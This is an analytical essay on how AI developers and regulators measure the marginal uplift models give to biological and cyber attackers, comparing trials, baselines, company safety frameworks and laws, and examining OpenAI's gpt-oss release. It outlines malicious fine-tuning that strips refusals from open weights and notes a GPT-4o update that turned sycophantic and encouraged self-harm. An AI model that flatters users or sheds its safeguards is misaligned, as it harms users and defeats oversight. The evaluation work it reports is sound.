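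The later estimate of 1.42 doesn't establish uplift either, because its interval includes both 1 (no effect) and values below 1 (the models hindered participants). Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the low completion rates were clear, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered. It suggests modest help, but the true effect could plausibly be zero or much larger.

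In a safety case, statistical significance matters less than whether the whole range falls below the developer's limit, the test already applied to the ransomware estimates. The trial supports a developer who had committed to tolerate a threefold increase, because the top of its range is 2.62, but not one who had committed to less than a doubling. By a standard calculation, a trial with this control group's success rate would need at least 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. That is more than three times the size of the largest published trial.

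### Larger gains on a screen

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), reported far larger gains for beginners using models from the same period. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments questions and programming tasks from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On seven of the eight sets, participants did much better with several AI models than with the internet alone. On one test of practical virology knowledge, their average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, above the 0.22 scored by experts using the internet.

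Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that the people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. (A success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 4.16 times those odds gives a success rate of about 18%.) A fair comparison of the two trials would use the same measure for both.

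The exception was a task on designing a virus, in which the group with AI did no better than the control group (0.53 against 0.58). Both groups had received the published paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed most of AI's advantage, because the remaining work was to interpret a document that the control group could read too. If they are right, much of the models' help in the other tasks was in finding and using scattered knowledge.

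Most of the gap between the two trials probably comes from the difference in their tasks. A beginner can copy a model's answer to a question about a laboratory procedure, but the model can't hold a pipette or judge by eye whether cells look healthy. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Models gave good instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong materials and sequences for assembling DNA, and beginners found it hard to get accurate answers from them.

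Evidence about newer models is thinner. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 when Mythos Preview worked as an agent, carrying out several steps by itself. That is again a ratio of about 2.5, but the trial was not the same as the one for Opus 4, so the match doesn't show that uplift stayed the same for a year. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. The trial therefore measures what Mythos Preview adds beyond both the internet and a model that Anthropic had already released.

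Controlled trials with people are even scarcer for cyberattacks, although attempts are far more common. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed novice learning with AI in hacking competitions and compared performance with that of people who had attempted a national challenge. The results can suggest that AI makes it easier to start, but without a randomly assigned control group, they can't separate the effect of AI from talent or practice. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which uses data from a real competition, reports that it is still unclear how much AI assistance improves performance on security tasks. A developer arguing that a model gives little uplift in cyberattacks must therefore rely mostly on benchmarks and expert judgment, as SaferAI did in the estimates described earlier.

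### How well the results carry over to real attackers

The trials conducted outside AI companies tested models that were no longer the newest when the results came out. RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and published in January 2024. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Their participants got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39, so the trial mostly measured older models. A new model may be much better at the step that stopped people before, so small uplift from an old model is weak evidence of small uplift from its successor. Large uplift from an old model is better evidence of large uplift from its successor, since newer models are rarely less knowledgeable.

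Participants also used the models badly. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often beat the beginners who had access to them. On one set of biology questions, the best model scored 0.61, while beginners with AI scored 0.42. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret photographs of their work. The researchers think the four hours of training they gave everyone may not have been enough, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. An attacker with months to practise, or with software that makes the model easier to use, might get more help from it. But the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the rest, so practice alone may not be enough.

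The tasks differ from a real attack in ways that can make uplift look too large or too small. A written plan leaves out the hands-on work, which is the hardest part, so a model that is good at writing can look more dangerous than it is. Hong and colleagues included the hands-on work but left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the process into separate tasks. A model might help a great deal with the missing parts, or hardly at all. Standard question sets can't measure this help either. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models now score close to the maximum on most published multiple-choice tests of biology, well above human experts. These tests can no longer distinguish a new model from an old one, and the laboratory trial suggests that a model can beat experts on them without helping beginners much with the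 laboratory work.

Uplift can also differ between beginners and specialists. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. Models could be more helpful to people who know what to ask, but only the biologists had the version without refusals, so expertise and refusals may each explain part of the gap. Walsh draws a related lesson from RAND's results, where who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

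It is also getting harder to keep control groups from using AI. In 2024, OpenAI could disqualify anyone caught using a chatbot, and an observer watched the biologists' screens. By 2025, search engines were placing AI answers above their results, and Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on each laptop and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, though excluding them changed no conclusion. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search setting without AI answers. They acknowledge they can't rule out secret use, but they think it unlikely because most participants on the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage and gained nothing by cheating.

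When people in the control group secretly use the model, it looks safer than it is. Suppose a model doubles people's chance of success, from 10% to 20%, and a quarter of the control group uses it in secret. The control group then succeeds 12.5% of the time, and the measured ratio of success rates falls from 2 to 1.6. A firewall also can't remove what people learned from AI before the trial began. Around half of the students in OpenAI's study already used chatbots every day in 2024.

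Completely isolating the control group from AI creates a different problem, because fewer and fewer attackers lack AI tools. Researchers can keep the control group isolated and measure what AI as a whole adds, or let it use existing models and measure what the new model adds to them. The second design is more realistic but gives a smaller number, which readers may mistake for the total effect of AI if they don't check what the control group could use.

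Poor reporting makes all of this harder to check. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI, mostly for purposes other than uplift, and found that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough. Cost is another obstacle. Walsh notes that a company paying for its own trial has an interest in the outcome, and that outside researchers may not get access to unreleased models or to versions without refusals.

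### Who has to prove what?

If the evidence is this weak, it matters who has to supply it. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He wrote that discussion of marginal risk had so far consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals. On this view, regulators should wait until someone has shown that AI adds to the danger.

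Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Casado among several people who want strong evidence before governments act. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard can prevent anyone from collecting it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to withhold the unflattering parts. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth, and the successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation.

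The history of tobacco should make people suspicious when an industry asks for more evidence, but it doesn't show whether the danger from AI is real. Casado could reply that many feared technologies turned out to be fairly safe, and that laws passed in a panic are hard to repeal. Casper and colleagues have a stronger argument. They want governments to begin with measures that help people identify and study the risks, and they think it makes no sense to postpone transparency rules for lack of evidence, since those rules would produce it. The Future of Life Institute's list shows no uplift trial for most of the seven developers it compared. If the law requires no testing, regulators who follow Casado's advice will be waiting for companies to volunteer the data that would justify regulating them.

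Casper and colleagues also discuss a more moderate proposal. Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on the marginal-risk framework with Kapoor, and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence when governments consider "highly committal policy". That would presumably include a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, which would end many legitimate uses, but not a duty to run a trial and publish the results. Casper and colleagues criticise the proposal's research milestones as too vague to guide anyone, but the two groups could probably agree on such a duty.

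Testing rules don't settle what to do when a trial is inconclusive, as the largest one was. The decision then depends on whether the regulator requires proof that models give significant uplift or proof that they don't give much. A regulator that acted only on significant uplift would have had no reason to act after the laboratory trial, or after most trials of that size, even if the models had doubled people's odds. A regulator that allowed release without extra safeguards only after a trial had ruled out a doubling would not have allowed it on the same data, because the interval extends to 2.62.

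Some researchers want to put the burden on developers. Zhang and colleagues want governments and developers either to show that a model doesn't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues recommend comparing a model with suitable base cases, leaving a margin of safety for uncertain estimates and erring on the side of safety when data are limited. Anthropic similarly added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out the uplift.

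Putting the burden on developers also has costs. If every company had to run a laboratory trial to rule out a doubling, a small firm with a harmless model might have to pay hundreds of volunteers for eight weeks before releasing it. The firm would do better with an inability argument, if its model is weak enough to fail the much cheaper tests that argument requires.

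## Which baselines do company policies and laws use?

In a hypothetical study, five groups of beginners attempt the same difficult laboratory task, each with different help. The success rate is 10% with internet search, 14% with the best AI models of 2023, 30% with today's best open-weight model, 36% with the developer's previous model, and 40% with the developer's new model. A developer that claims its new model adds little has to choose which baseline, like the first four here, to compare it with.

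| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Points the new model adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 10% | 30 | 4.0 |
| Best models of 2023 | 14% | 26 | 2.9 |
| Best open-weight model today | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Developer's previous model | 36% | 4 | 1.1 |

The new model is equally helpful in every row. Suppose the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that added more than 15 points. It would have to add them if it compared the model with internet search or the models from 2023, but not if it used either of the newer baselines. A limit stated as a ratio has the same problem. Under the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4, the new model would fail clearly when compared with internet search, fail narrowly when compared with the models from 2023, and pass easily when compared with the others. A company whose policy names no baseline can choose one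 after seeing the results.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into pre-AI ones, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, and post-AI ones, which include the models already available. They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which they used. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines would lead to the boiling-frog problem, in which small increases in risk add up.

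The label "pre-AI" is a little loose, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 2023 baseline can include a capable chatbot. This may matter little in biology, if GPT-4 gave as little uplift as OpenAI's trial suggested. More importantly, a 2023 baseline does not change when somebody releases a new model. If a rival published an open-weight model next month that brought beginners to 40%, the new model in the example would still add 26 points to the 2023 baseline, but it would add nothing to what people could already get.

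A baseline without modern AI can mean either a past year or the present day without the AI. Suppose that 10% of beginners could have done the task with a search engine in 2021. Since then, companies that sell DNA have begun to check orders more carefully, so only 4% would succeed with a search engine today. With the new model, 12% do. A developer using the 2021 baseline would find an increase of only two percentage points, although the model triples the present-day success rate. An old baseline can also overstate the model's effect. If a scientist published a clear protocol in 2024, a developer using the 2021 baseline would credit the model with help that beginners can now get from a search engine.

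The present day without AI is therefore the better baseline for measuring what AI contributes, but it is becoming harder to observe. For their cyberattack estimates, Murray and colleagues used a baseline of this kind, the risk if nobody used large language models. They relied heavily on historical rates and incident reports. As criminals start to use AI routinely, new incident reports will include attacks that used it, so researchers who want a baseline without AI will have to use older records, and their baseline will be a past year instead of the present.

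A baseline without AI makes little sense for some dangers. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction, has no such baseline. It can't happen without AI systems, so all of the risk counts as marginal. A developer that used a baseline that included existing AI systems could subtract the risk posed by other companies' systems from its own, even though its system might escape control independently of theirs.

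Choosing a post-AI baseline still leaves open whose models to include. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should contain the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. In the example, the added risk is 4 points if the company's own systems are included and 10 if they are not. A company that includes its own earlier models treats danger it created as part of the background. Koessler and colleagues also ask whether a company should include systems it expects competitors to release. If companies did this, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to, and those expectations could all be correct.

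Raman and colleagues observe that studies of uplift in chemical, biological and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet search, whether or not the researchers say so. They accept that comparing a model with other language models could help judge what a particular release adds. But they oppose using existing models as the baseline for policy, and they object most strongly when a developer justifies each open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous release.

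### The case for a moving baseline

The best-known defence of the post-AI approach comes from the companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts "static historical standards", which a developer fixes at a point in time and never adjusts, with "marginal risk assessments", which measure what a model adds to what is already possible. These terms can be confusing, because a comparison with a 2023 baseline also measures marginal risk. The two approaches differ in whether the baseline is updated over time.

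The Forum gives three reasons for doubting that a fixed baseline can last. A company that keeps a fixed baseline may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. Companies may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as in the example of the DNA suppliers. The Forum gives the same warning about a moving baseline as Alaga and Chen, calling the problem "risk creep", and adds that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model.

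Only the point about changing threats concerns the accuracy of the measurement, and a developer can deal with it by comparing the model with today's world without AI. The other two concern the burden a fixed baseline places on the company, which may be real but doesn't make the model any less dangerous. A developer could publish its measurement against a world without AI, then argue separately that expensive safeguards would achieve little while its rivals had none. Readers could then see both the size of the danger and the reason for tolerating it. Moving the baseline instead builds that reason into the measurement, where readers can't see it.

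The Forum says that the question remains open and that the industry would benefit from harmonised practices. In one approach it describes, developers commit to safety standards at least as stringent as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This commitment gives some protection if the baseline is the average of careful companies, but almost any safeguards would meet a baseline set by a careless one.

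Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, be more open about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Naming the baseline takes a company almost no effort. A developer with the invented results above could publish the whole table. The last recommendation is much harder, since no single company controls the total risk. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes developers' baselines as varied and their use of marginal risk as inconsistent. It cites Alaga and Chen on the dangers of shifting baselines, so it is only partly independent evidence.

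### How companies define a dangerous ability

In a safety framework, the baseline matters most in the definition of a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and finds such thresholds in nine. Six of these thresholds, applied to the invented model, lead to very different results.

| Company | What it compares the model with | Points added in the example |
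|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (biology and chemistry) | Tools available in 2021 | About 30 |
| Google DeepMind (weapons) | A world without generative AI | 30 |
| Anthropic (novel weapons) | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | 26 |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | 10 |
| Amazon | Publicly available research or existing tools | 30 if "tools" excludes AI, 4 or 10 if not |
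| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other advanced models | 4 or 10 |

Where the table gives two low figures, which one applies depends on whether the baseline includes the developer's own previous model. The Microsoft, Amazon and Meta wordings date from February 2025, and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

OpenAI uses the baseline with the oldest fixed date. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the baseline leaves out every modern chatbot, and OpenAI can't use them to argue that a model falls below this threshold. OpenAI repeated the 2021 baseline in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements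 in California and the European Union. It said then that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI is less consistent elsewhere in the same documents. In the 2026 document, the tier below this one covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", with no date. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so a model could help a novice much more than the tools of 2021 but very little more than a search engine of 2026, and so fit both tiers. OpenAI would presumably apply the higher one, but it does not say so. The cyberattack tiers have no date either. A model reaches the second of them by removing "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, so it arguably would not qualify if an earlier model had already removed the same bottlenecks.

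OpenAI uses a different baseline year, 2024, for AI that speeds up AI research. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "High" threshold as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what the researchers could do in 2024. They had AI coding tools by then, so this baseline includes some help from AI. OpenAI may have chosen 2024 because it presumably has better records of its researchers' productivity for that year than for 2021.

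For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", relative to a baseline without generative AI. Because the threshold is based on expected harm and not only on the chance of success, a model could in principle cross it just by attracting more attackers. For security against theft, however, Google DeepMind does compare a model with existing AI models. According to Williams and colleagues, it may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's abilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

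Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined safety levels by risk relative to a strict pre-AI baseline, which excluded other advanced AI systems. Anthropic could lower a model's level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not because other companies' language models had spread. By June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic was using a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model's risk before safeguards.

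The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps a 2023 baseline for only one of its thresholds, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and the policy gives no baseline for it. Those people could get help from many models by 2026, so the missing baseline matters more than it would have in 2023.

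For research automation, Anthropic compares the pace of AI progress with the pace it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such contributions. The threshold is reached if one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace, and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. Comparing each year with the previous one would be much more lenient. If AI raised the pace by 40% every year, no year would show a doubling, although after three years progress would be about 2.7 times as fast as at the start.

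Microsoft's baseline changes as new tools and models are released. When Microsoft decides whether a model has a dangerous ability and at what level, it considers how much the model adds to "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". A strong open-weight release from another company could therefore put Microsoft's next model in a lower category. One advantage of including open-weight models is that their developers can't make the baseline outdated by withdrawing them.

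Amazon's wording could describe a baseline with or without other AI models. Its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks concern material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". The internet search example suggests a world without AI, but "existing tools" would ordinarily include a chatbot that anyone can use. Williams and colleagues also conclude only that the phrase might include other models.

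Meta sets the hardest test for calling a model dangerous. A model reaches its "critical" threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified, which Meta defines to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies finished equally dangerous models in the same week, either one would be enough for the attack, so neither would be critical under a strict reading of this definition. Yet the critical threshold is the one at which Meta promises to stop development if it can't reduce the danger. A model below it could still reach the "high" or "moderate" thresholds, which Meta defines by the amount of uplift towards a scenario. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

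Some companies define a dangerous ability with little or no comparison to what people can already do. Magic, which makes coding models, describes a model that a non-expert could use to make a viable pandemic agent. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in biology includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Other companies' releases can't make such a threshold harder to reach. However, a model might reach it even if people could already do the same thing by other means. This is a minor drawback for a new pandemic agent, because few people can make one now, but it would be a serious one for ordinary phishing emails.

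### Pre-AI thresholds and post-AI decisions

A company can use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide what to do about it. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment, while a separate provision allowed it to reconsider its safeguards based on what competitors did. OpenAI combines its 2021 baseline with a similar provision. These frameworks are therefore less strict than their thresholds alone suggest.

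Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has argued that safety depends on the whole industry and that it cannot commit to following all its industry recommendations on its own. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on its models' risks, which must assess, for each threat, the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution may be limited.

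The policy also defines "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is a post-AI baseline. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument and judges the industry's absolute risk to be high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must all approve the report.

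Requiring both figures is better than reporting only the smaller one. But the extra disclosures depend on Anthropic's own judgment of whether the industry's absolute risk is high. The word "unavoidably" also implies that other companies' models are a fixed part of the world, although those companies could have decided differently. A rival could make the same assumption about Anthropic's models.

### American laws and guidance

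Legislators also choose a baseline when they define the harms a developer must guard against. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take precautions against "critical harms" from models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. A smaller model could therefore have counted as an existing source. Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B with roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, so the developer of a covered model could have argued that Llama already gave the same answers.

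California closed this gap in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Foundation models of any size are ruled out as sources, so a developer can point to a textbook or a website but not to another chatbot that gives the same answer. This is a pre-AI baseline, at least for information, although it would be difficult to apply if a developer pointed to a website where someone had posted a chatbot's instructions.

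The exclusion covers only information. A model can also help by correcting a beginner's mistakes or carrying out steps of an attack, and for that kind of help the test under SB 53 is whether the model "materially" contributes to the harm. A developer could argue that its model's contribution is not material if an attacker would have got equal help from another model. The law doesn't expressly settle that argument, and it doesn't set a baseline for companies' own thresholds. The provision quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's tiers with a 2021 baseline are one way to comply, and a framework with a post-AI baseline might be another, as long as the company publishes and follows it.

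New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, so it probably treats other models in much the same way.

Federal guidance has been more accepting of comparisons with other models, partly because it was written with open weights in mind. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, published a report on whether the government should restrict the release of powerful open models. The NTIA weighed the risks and benefits of open weights relative to closed models and other existing technology, so earlier AI models could count as part of the baseline. It recommended monitoring the risks without restricting open weights for the time being. But it also said that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It wanted the comparison to prevent unfairly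 strict rules for open models, and it expected developers of both open and closed models to manage the risks.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for American industry, also emphasised marginal risk in AI 800-1, its January 2025 draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The guidance is voluntary, and the draft did not limit developers to a baseline without AI.

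### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define measurable risk tiers based on what each model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The requirement does not specify a baseline for these tiers, so a company can use OpenAI's 2021 tools or something much more recent.

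Another part of the Code does give earlier models a formal role. A company may skip some of the work, such as independent outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score higher than the reference on relevant tests by more than the margin of error, and the company must not know of any difference that would foreseeably increase the risk. The reference must generally have passed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The company must also know enough about the reference's design and safeguards, and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. These conditions favour the company's own earlier models, because a company rarely knows enough about a competitor's closed model.

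The Code's rule makes a much narrower claim than that equally capable models are already available. A developer can support the availability claim by pointing to a dangerous model, because all that matters is that people can get it, whereas the Code's rule requires a model whose risks the developer can regard as acceptable. The rule supplies a premise that arguments from marginal risk usually lack, which is that the baseline itself is tolerable. It is weakest for reference models that qualify by their age, since nobody may have fully assessed them.

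The Code comes closer to accepting the availability claim for theft. Its security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one he can download for free. In the invented example, the best open-weight model brings beginners to 30%. If the same ranking held across the models' abilities, a company whose model brought them to 28% would be exempt, while the developer of the new model, at 40%, would have to protect it. Williams and colleagues read the commitment as permitting comparisons with open models for security, but they find it less clear whether a company may justify weaker safeguards against misuse by comparing its model with a competitor's.

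## Which releases were defended by pointing to models already available?

A developer that relies on a post-AI baseline has to name the existing models and compare its own with them. OpenAI did both in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models in years. It published its tests, its reasoning and its answers to outside reviewers, so its defence of the release is unusually easy to examine.

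### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A company can correct a mistake in a closed model. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month and which OpenAI cannot withdraw.

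Developers of earlier open models had often estimated a model's danger by measuring how frequently it refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argue that this tests the wrong model, because determined attackers can retrain the weights until the refusals disappear. Before the release, they retrained the larger model themselves to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

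Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. One part of the retraining rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. The other part trained the model further, either on biology questions with a web browser or on hacking exercises with the usual software tools. They published only an outline of the method and kept the retrained models private.

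OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company asked whether attackers could bring the model up to the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry or for cyberattacks, and whether the release would significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models in general. OpenAI defines "High" in biology by comparison with the tools of 2021, so its defence combined a pre-AI baseline with a post-AI one.

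Wallace and colleagues judged the retrained model against the threshold by comparing it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below "High". They used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. They also compared the retrained model with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. Their four main biology tests gave these results.

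| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known practical knowledge | 80% | Below | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Written answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
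| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Lower | Clearly above all those tested |

(On the first test, the model card puts o3 ahead instead. Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, so their figures don't match the card's exactly.)

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a web browser.

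The retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused these exercises, and it seldom used the browser. On professional-level exercises it scored three points below o3, and in simulated attacks on whole networks every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional ones. That may be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Wallace and colleagues compared the model only with o3 on hacking, so their argument there relied entirely on the model's weakness.

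In biology, OpenAI used both arguments. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach "High". On most of the tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss without being retrained itself. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available to everyone, but would not significantly advance them. They say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

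### How much the comparison can support

The comparison with other open models was uneven, and mostly exaggerated the relative danger of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, and ran most of the rivals without a browser. An attacker could improve Kimi K2 with the same methods, so gpt-oss's true lead is probably smaller than measured. The researchers could not afford to retrain every rival and considered an error in this direction acceptable.

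The set of rivals also changed during the work. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead of it. Then Alibaba and Moonshot AI released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, too late for SecureBio to test them. OpenAI added both to its own tests and reported that they performed well enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. gpt-oss had not become any safer in the meantime, and OpenAI did not say whether it would have released the model if R1-0528 had still been the strongest rival.

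OpenAI also offered as evidence that gpt-oss was not special the fact that no single open model consistently beat the others in biology. But an attacker can use more than one model. If one open model is best at explaining procedures and a new one is best at finding mistakes in them, an attacker can use each for what it does best, even though neither is ahead on average. The retrained gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the open models in finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. That skill may matter more than most, since evidence from uplift trials suggests that beginners fail at the laboratory work. However, all the models scored below the experts on it, so the lead may not have made much practical difference.

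Wallace and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Their training data were limited, and attackers might build better software around the model. Some differences in score could be due to chance. They also compared models only on test scores, although a model could be more useful to attackers because it is easier to retrain or cheaper to run. They warn developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach "High" or beyond without a clear jump in any single release.

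### What reviewers and critics made of it

OpenAI invited three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models. METR (2025) describes METR's role, which was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process led to the removal of a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper but did not change its conclusions.

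METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Some improved the evidence directly. For example, the test on published laboratory procedures had been overestimating the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. But METR could not find out what result would have counted as "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them.

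The claim that gpt-oss was too weak to be dangerous has a serious gap. Readers know that OpenAI placed the model below its "High" threshold, but not how far below it was or whether the threshold was sensible. According to METR, o3 was close to that threshold. It had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, and only the test on published procedures kept it below. The retrained gpt-oss did nearly as well as o3.

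Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* collected several researchers' reactions to gpt-oss. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. He saw a chance of about 25% that people would later conclude the model had been "High" under OpenAI's own framework, but he thought that on balance the release made the world safer. David Manheim, who dislikes open release of the most advanced models, thought gpt-oss unlikely to be more useful than the unmonitored models people could already get, which in his view "can already enable bioterrorism".

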